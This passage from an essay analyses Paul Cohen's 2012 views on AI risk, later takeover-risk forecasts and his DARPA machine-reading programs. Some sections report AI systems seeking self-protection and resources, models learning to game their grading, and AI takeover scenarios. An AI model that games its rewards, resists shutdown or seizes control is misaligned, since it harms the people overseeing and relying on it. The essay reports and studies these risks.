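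Cohen asserted the first premise. He never denied the second, and he wrote of general intelligence as a set of problems to solve. The fourth is hard to doubt, since few difficult research problems take only months. His answer to question 5 was about how far off the machine was, which affects when the work must start but not whether it must come first. To avoid the conclusion, he would have to reject the third premise or argue that early work is impossible or unnecessary.

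He could reject the third by saying that more output is not loss of control. Uther similarly distinguished intelligence from motivation, saying that a hired person has their own goals while an AI works toward its owner's. Steve Omohundro had argued the opposite in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, claiming that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Kruel found this unconvincing and thought it assumed the kind of AI it warned about. Either way, separating output from control is awkward for Cohen, because he had credited people's control to the narrowness of their assistants, which implies that a general machine would be harder to control. A machine vastly more productive than people would also produce more than they could check.

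Another reply is that nobody can design safety for an unknown system. Pei Wang asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove airplanes safe before building one. He also argued that experience shapes an AI as much as its design does, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. J. Storrs Hall compared demanding such proof to allowing no births until a DNA test could prove that the baby would never sin. Both are good objections to requiring proof but weaker objections to preparation, and Hall himself wanted developers to vet AI with standard testing. Some early work carried over to systems that its inventors hadn't seen. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgments of its behavior. They tried it on simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions.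 Still, in 2012 hardly anyone could have guessed what kind of system to prepare for, so this was probably Cohen's best reply at the time.

Finally, he could say that general reasoning would arrive in stages, so partial progress would give warning and people could start on safety when it got close. This has proved partly true. Developers now measure how near they are to self-improving AI, and Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. But the warnings are easy to miss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up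 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The warnings can also be short. At the start of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The argument about order is now about how to act on such warnings. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies commit not to pass a given level of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models to a set standard. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in basing the limit on loss. For example, companies could stay within the limit and get more out of reinforcement learning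 instead.

### The dispute over question 5

The question is partly to blame. One LessWrong member suggested rewording it as a hypothetical: if it became possible in 100 years to build an AI that could improve itself far beyond human ability, how important would it be to know by then how to make it safe?

Kruel objected that this would lead respondents to the desired answer, like asking how important their own lives were to them. He thought the dispute was over the hypothesis. The member replied that the original question already assumed the same possibility, and that Kruel should ask separately how likely it was. The rewording also didn't force an answer, since respondents could still say, as several had, that things would be fine by default or that nobody could guarantee safety anyway.

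Cohen's answer illustrates why the member was right. The hypothetical assumes that the first step will happen, so it would have kept him from replying that the step was far off. Kruel changed the question after another member complained that the answers weren't very informative. He now asked how important it was to research the risks of such AI before attempting to build it, which dropped the demand for proof but still let people answer that the AI was a long way off.

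### "From where I sit today, near zero"

In question 6, Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of AI capable of self-modification" that nobody had proved safe. He also wrote it in symbols as a conditional probability, the chance of extinction given that someone creates such an AI.

Cohen's "near zero" may refer to the overall chance of extinction from this kind of AI, not the chance of extinction if someone builds it. The overall chance is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of extinction if they do. With invented figures of 2 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, the overall chance is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. Someone with those beliefs could call the risk near zero and also think the technology extraordinarily dangerous.

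Cohen seems to have meant the overall figure, since he wrote "from where I sit today" and had just said twice that such AI was out of reach. If so, his answer reveals very little about how dangerous he thought the AI would be. It also needs a time limit, because he had called the first step hard but not impossible, and the chance of someone taking it could be high given enough time. The overall risk would then stay near zero only if the conditional risk were also near zero, and he gave no argument for that.

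His colleagues' answers were also hard to compare. Uther and Nils Nilsson answered an earlier version of the questions.

| Respondent | Rapid self-improvement | Human extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Cohen | "Quite sure", once a machine can understand what it reads | "Near zero" |
| Pei Wang | Unconvinced | Possible, but a probability makes little sense |
| J. Storrs Hall | Depends on the cost of computing; "probably trivial" in 2050 | "Unlikely but not inconceivable" |
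| William Uther | Unlikely | Does not expect AI that hunts people down; an off switch is easy to build |
| Nils Nilsson | 5% within hours, 50% within days, 90% within five years | 0.01% this century |

Nilsson's figures leave less room for this ambiguity than Cohen's. He thought machines able to do most human jobs were very likely by 2100, and that a leap to superhuman ability was very likely soon after. Even if 0.01 percent was his overall estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, he must have thought superhuman AI very unlikely to kill everyone, or badly built AI very rare. Forum members found this combination of estimates odd, though one defended it, arguing that machines built to do jobs would have limited aims.

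Cohen thought the danger was "mostly on the human side". People would go on being "lazy, self-righteous, jingoistic, squanderers of our tiny little planet". He wouldn't worry much about "Dr. Evil and her Annihilating AI" because he thought it much more likely that people would wreck their universities and fight over the remaining water and land, destroying first the research that could produce intelligent machines and then the planet.

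If research collapses first, nobody builds the AI. That is a reason for a low overall figure, but not for thinking that the AI would be safe if someone built it. Forum members complained that several respondents treated very bad events as equivalent to extinction, although wars over resources would probably leave survivors. Another member answered that some people may consider the death of half of humanity about as bad as extinction, but Kruel had asked about extinction itself.

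### More recent estimates

AI researchers have since given much higher figures. In the 2023 survey by Korzekwa and others, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that people would lose control of the AI, the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and the wording evidently matters a lot, but neither median is near zero.

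Christiano, who commented on an earlier installment of Kruel's interviews and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is far more worried. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This contradicts Uther's confidence in the off switch. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano reasons that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

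Paul Christiano has put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the risk within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. If the two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply a takeover risk of about 30% given such a superintelligence (0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3). This is the kind of estimate requested in question 6, but for takeover rather than extinction. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, which is a weaker claim than extinction.

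Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with forecasts of this kind, but they don't share Cohen's view that general AI is far off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that people and organizations will determine how fast AI changes society. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to reform its institutions. Cohen also worried about the state of human institutions, but he gave this as a reason to worry less about AI.

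## Programs for machines that read and collaborate, and later essays, 2013–2026

Cohen joined DARPA in September 2013, twenty months after Kruel published his answers. His first program, Big Mechanism, paid researchers to build machines that read scientific papers. His reason resembled the worry he had expressed to Kruel about people wrecking the planet. In *DARPA to Bring Chattiness to Computers*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA, he said that people are good at interfering with systems they need to survive but don't understand, such as the climate and the economy. He said no one could understand such a system as a whole, so computers would have to help.

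He wanted the help to take the form of causal models, and the program's name was a dig at "big data". DARPA's *Big Mechanism Seeks the “Whys” Hidden in Big Data* (2014) illustrates the difference between the two with John Snow's map of the 1854 cholera epidemic in London. The map linked deaths to a water pump, but Snow had to work out that the pump was spreading the disease. Someone who knows the cause can predict what will happen if the pump is shut. In a 2015 article in *Physical Biology*, Cohen wrote that science produces causal models of small fragments of a complicated system, and that these fragments are scattered across a vast literature.

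He started with cancer because papers in that field state outright which protein affects which, while causes are harder to identify in sociology or economics. The program's budget was $45 million over four and a half years, according to Pharmafile's *How ‘deep reading’ of the scientific literature will benefit pharma* (2015). One of the article's two authors was Eduard Hovy of Carnegie Mellon University, which had one of the twelve funded teams.

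### From a sentence to an explanation

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "BREK phosphorylates MOLT in melanoma cells." BREK and MOLT are invented proteins. Phosphorylating a protein means attaching a phosphate group to it, which often switches it on or off.

First, the software reads the sentence and fills in a record, which the program called an index card, with BREK as the first participant, MOLT as the second and "adds phosphate" as the interaction. It keeps the sentence as evidence. It then matches each name to an entry in a standard database, a step researchers call grounding. Grounding is hard because genes and proteins have many names. Pharmafile lists three names for the gene KRAS and five for its protein, which interacts with about 150 others that have several names each. Papers also contain mistakes. The Carnegie Mellon team found one that cited a study for the claim that a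 protein activates certain genes, when the study had reported that it represses them.

The second step is assembly. Another paper may report the same interaction under an older name for BREK, so the software merges the two cards and keeps both sentences as evidence. A third paper reports that MOLT, once phosphorylated, phosphorylates a protein called SENN, so the model now has a chain from BREK to MOLT to SENN. To simulate it, a computer needs details that the sentences leave out, such as whether two proteins must bind before one can alter the other. *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* (Gyori, Bachman and colleagues, 2017) describes INDRA, software that adds such details and can then produce several types of model from the same statements.

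The last step is reasoning. Researchers give melanoma cells a drug that blocks BREK and find less phosphorylated SENN than before. The software looks for a path from the drug to the measurement and finds that with BREK blocked, less MOLT is phosphorylated, so less SENN is too. A biologist can check every link against the sentence it came from. If the reading software had recorded the first sentence backwards, with MOLT acting on BREK, this path wouldn't exist.

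### How well the machines read

MITRE (2018), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, evaluated each step. In the reading evaluation, four teams had a week to process 1,000 papers. Scientists on each team also had three days to filter or correct the machine's cards for 100 of those papers. MITRE's biologists then checked the cards from 8 to 13 papers per team. A card counted as correct if it had the right participants and the right interaction, even if the grounding was wrong.

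| Team | Cards correct, machine alone | Cards correct after human editing | Correct cards a day, machine alone | Correct cards a day after human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 96% | 62 | 8 |
| 2 | 23% | 67% | 342 | 25 |
| 3 | 63% | 95% | 110 | 24 |
| 4 | 49% | 58% | 695 | 215 |

Editing made every team's cards more accurate. Daily output fell partly because the human editors had fewer than a quarter as many papers per day to work from. These percentages overstate the machines' performance, since MITRE skipped duplicates and cards about background or methods. Fewer than half of each team's cards reported a distinct experimental finding.

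MITRE had hoped to use human readers to produce an answer key, but the readers disagreed too much. Eight scientists with little training in this work read 37 of the papers. MITRE looked at 35 interactions from papers that more than one scientist had read, and only 19 appeared on a second reader's cards. Of the 40 cards it checked in detail, 34 had the right proteins and interaction, but only 3 also had the right database entries. Some scientists had chosen the gorilla or frog version of a protein. The instructions may have been unclear, which would explain part of this.

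The machines were much better at grounding. When MITRE gave them the scientists' cards to correct, the best system raised the number of fully correct cards from 3 to 26. The combination beat either alone because people were better at working out what a sentence meant and machines were better at looking things up. At least for the software of the time, this is good evidence for the partnership between people and machines that Cohen had preferred in 2012.

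For the next round, three MITRE biologists wrote their own answer key for ten papers. One system found 22 of the 29 simple interactions, in which one protein binds another or adds or removes a phosphate. The systems did badly on the 21 composite or indirect interactions, such as "BREK, when bound to a third protein, phosphorylates MOLT". One system found four of them and the other three systems found none.

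### Explaining what drugs do

Even with errors like these, the systems did well at explaining experiments. MITRE gave six teams twenty results from a published study of melanoma cells. In each result, a drug had raised or lowered the amount of a phosphorylated protein by more than half. An explanation counted as plausible if it connected the drug's target to that protein, made biological sense and had a source for every link. The six systems plausibly explained 19, 17, 13, 11, 11 and 4 of the results.

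Explaining 17 was arguably more impressive than explaining 19. In the system that explained 19, people supplied part of the starting model, reviewed what the machines had read and picked out the explanatory paths. The system that explained 17 had none of that help, although it relied on databases and filters that experts had built. Machine reading contributed 18 of the 29 interactions it used, compared with 10 of 25 in the other system.

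Both did well partly because they had many sources to choose from. A misreading in one paper matters less if the software can accept only claims found in several papers. The explanations were also short, typically two or three links, and in some cases the drug acted directly on the protein the researchers had measured.

The teams proposed several different plausible explanations for some results, and nobody tested in a laboratory which were right. The teams were also explaining results that were already known, whereas Cohen had argued in 1991 that researchers should make predictions. In a harder round on another set of melanoma data, the teams came closer to prediction. They proposed two different enzymes as the link between a group of drugs and the same effect, and an experiment could decide between them. Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues (2018) went further in *Large-scale automated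 machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms*. They combined machine-read interactions with human-curated ones and identified many previously unknown sets of altered pathways in seven types of cancer.

MITRE credits Cohen with helping to shape the evaluation, which followed much of the advice in his 2005 essay. Each round required a new ability before the teams had perfected the last one, so within a few years they had reading, assembly and reasoning working together, though all imperfectly. But biologists had to do most of the scoring by hand, which is why MITRE checked so few papers.

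Cohen describes a larger experiment in Defense Media Network's *Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Science*, an essay he wrote for a volume on DARPA's first sixty years. In 2016, machines started from a published model of 336 genes, found and read 95,000 articles, and extracted nearly a million causal claims. They filtered these claims into one model that explained 25 known effects of drugs. The process took less than a day, and he says the machines worked alone.

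This was far more reading than any person could do, but it didn't set off the rapid takeoff in output that he had predicted for machines that understand what they read. He wrote in the same essay that the machines lacked this understanding. They "don't know what scientists are talking about", because they knew little about the things named in a paper. For example, they could extract that BREK phosphorylates MOLT without knowing why anyone would care.

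### "Add one more"

Cohen's next program, Communicating with Computers, began in 2015 and was about conversation. He complained to AFCEA that people treat computers like power tools. He wanted to tell his phone he had a 10 a.m. flight and ask when to get up, which would require the phone to ask him questions in return.

The program was based on a theory of communication described on DARPA's *CwC* page. According to the theory, people build complex ideas from a fairly small set of elementary ones. Language only partly specifies which complex idea the speaker has in mind, and the listener uses context to fill in the rest.

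Nextgov's *DARPA seeks to deepen human connections with machines* gives an example from DARPA's call for proposals, the instruction "add one more". A child looking at toy blocks can tell what this might mean. If the blocks form a tower, it probably means putting another block on top. If there are two towers side by side, it may mean building a third. The words and the elementary ideas (a block, an action, a place to put it) are the same in both cases, so the listener has to look at the blocks to know how to combine the ideas.

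DARPA set three tasks. In the easiest, a person and a machine built structures from blocks together. In the next, the machine could read widely in the biology literature while a biologist judged which of its models were plausible. In the hardest, the person and the machine took turns adding sentences to a story, which Cohen described in DARPA (2015) as "a parlor game for humans, but a tremendous challenge for computers". The story could be about anything, so the machine would need broad common sense. In 2005, he had wanted universal coverage for the same reason.

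None of these tasks has a single right answer, so MITRE couldn't score them the way it had scored index cards. *Assessing Open-Ended Human-Computer Collaboration Systems* (Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2021) describes the method MITRE used instead. The evaluators listed eight properties of a good partner, such as awareness of context, and broke each into observable behaviors, which they called Hallmarks. Two Hallmarks are that the machine asks clarifying questions when it needs to and that it takes the initiative when appropriate. The evaluators looked for these behaviors in conversation logs, surveyed the users, and sometimes had outsiders rate the finished work. They gave no overall score because the importance of each Hallmark varies by task.

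The published results come from systems at various stages of development, and they are mixed:

- **Blocks.** A person could teach one system what a "corner" was by giving it simpler facts, such as that the width is two and the second row has one block. Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues (2021), in *Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration*, reproduce this exchange, which is the program's theory in miniature. They also show an early version of the system producing a description of a shape so garbled that nobody could follow it.
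- **Biology.** Five biologists each spent about an hour putting their own research questions to a system called Bob. Of the requests that got an answer, 45 percent referred back to something earlier in the conversation, with words like "those", and Bob generally understood. But in 5 percent of all exchanges it gave no useful reply to a request very close to something it could do.
- **Stories.** Outside raters scored stories that people wrote alone at 4.87 out of 7 for creativity, and stories written with an early system's help at 4.84. With another system, users accepted only about 4 percent of the suggestions, though 110 of the 121 stories contained at least some of its text. Of 100 survey responses, 48 agreed that the system had made the result better and 32 disagreed.

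The Hallmarks helped developers see what to fix next, but they are less useful for measuring progress. Kozierok and colleagues warn against using them to compare systems, and had not tested whether different evaluators would reach the same judgments. The simple comparison of creativity scores is more informative than most of the Hallmark results because it tested whether the partnership helped, and showed no evidence that it did.

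AFCEA opens with a forecast, evidently Cohen's, that people would be communicating with machines in about five years. ChatGPT appeared between seven and eight years later, in late 2022, so the forecast was a little early but good for its time. DARPA had planned to build a library of elementary ideas and algorithms for combining them, but chatbots turned out to work without either. The theory behind the plan could still be right about communication, since a model may learn its own elementary ideas and combine them.

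### Models for people who have to decide

Cohen's last DARPA program, World Modelers, aimed to connect existing models. A food shortage, for example, can involve soil, weather, migration and politics, and different specialists model each of these. In the Defense Media Network essay, Cohen cites an Australian land-use study that joined nine such models and took about a hundred person-years of work. World Modelers was meant to greatly reduce that work, so that a government could see what a policy might do before adopting it. People would still assemble the models and make the decisions.

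As a dean at Pittsburgh, Cohen was still making this case. In *Modeling and Managing Complicated Systems*, Cohen (2020) proposed that machines maintain causal models of whole fields and send new findings to scientists, who now have to find and read papers one at a time. His slogan was "If humans cannot, then machines must." He ended with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of intelligent species in the galaxy and includes a term for how long they last. He argued that a species that can damage the systems it depends on, but has no models of them, survives only through resilience and luck. Cohen, who in 2012 had given human folly as a reason not to worry much about AI, now treated it as a reason to build more AI.

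The same paper dismisses machine learning as a "pretty lightweight elephant in the room". Cohen argued that it finds correlations, classifies and predicts, but generally can't answer the question "Why?" He said it had contributed almost nothing to his programs, which he had designed to push researchers to look for causes. Within three months, OpenAI published GPT-3, a machine learning model that could write about nearly any subject.

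His distinction between correlation and cause is sound, but it doesn't show that machine learning can't acquire causal knowledge. He had pointed out that causes are hard to extract from data and much easier to find in text, where scientists state them. A model that learns to predict scientific text therefore learns many causal claims. It also learns false ones, so the claims still need checking against each other and against data, which Cohen wanted machines to do.

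### What would make a program creative

In 2026 Cohen wrote essays for Right Click Save on the language of digital art, in which he returned to what machines can do. His father, the painter Harold Cohen, spent 48 years working on AARON, a program that made drawings and paintings.

*The Trouble with Terminology* (Cohen, 2026) is about words such as "creativity", "autonomy" and "collaboration", which Cohen compares to a family of skunks that people keep inviting back. He would let artists keep using these words about programs, but asks them to say what the program does to justify the word, which he calls the constructive stance. For example, an artist may call a program bold if "bold" means that it picks colors from the upper end of a range of saturation. Cohen doesn't claim that this is the same as human boldness. As more people build bold programs, they may notice what these programs have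 in common and arrive at a precise definition, as he says happened with "learning" in AI.

MITRE's Hallmarks had already done something similar for "collaboration", and Cohen had contributed to the first version. He is now stricter about the word, warning that it implies shared goals and a wish to help, which usually overstates what a program can do. He criticizes his father for writing of a "peculiarly intimate relationship" with AARON without saying what it consisted of.

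His companion essay in Right Click Save applies the stance to creativity. AARON could produce original pictures endlessly, but they all resembled one another, and only Harold could change the kind of picture it made. Harold concluded that a program's creativity is limited by "its ability to modify its own criteria", not by its ability to modify its code. By criteria he meant the standards an artist uses to decide what is worth making and how to represent the world. Paul Cohen agrees. He accepts that programs already modify programs, and thinks that with enough data and computing power they can probably learn to make better art. But to the best of his knowledge, nobody has built a program that develops its own criteria over time as an artist does, though he wouldn't bet against it happening.

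This test depends on the word "own", which is as vague as any on his list. Someone could instruct a language model to write down its criteria for a good picture, make a hundred pictures, criticize them, revise the criteria and repeat this for a year. Both its criteria and its pictures would change. Cohen could answer that a person set up the process and that the standards came from human writing. But artists also get their first standards from teachers and other people's art, and many work on commission, so disqualifying the program for these reasons would seem to disqualify artists too.

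By his own rule, Cohen should say what behavior would settle the matter, but he doesn't quite do so in the essay. His best hint is Harold's idea that an artist's criteria change slowly and build on a long history. An observer could test for that by leaving a program alone for a year and checking whether its stated criteria develop in a connected way rather than drift at random, whether the changes show up in the pictures, and whether they go beyond anything in its instructions. A program that passed would have a fair claim to the word.

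Self-modification is also more worrying when an AI changes its own criteria than when it changes its code, because an AI that revises its goals may stop doing what its owner wants. Cohen wonders whether his father, Harold, was wary of a self-directed AARON, but the reason he gives is artistic. When the program learned to do all its own drawing and coloring, Harold felt that their dialog had ended, and this caused his biggest personal crisis in years. Neither essay gives a new estimate of the risk from AI.
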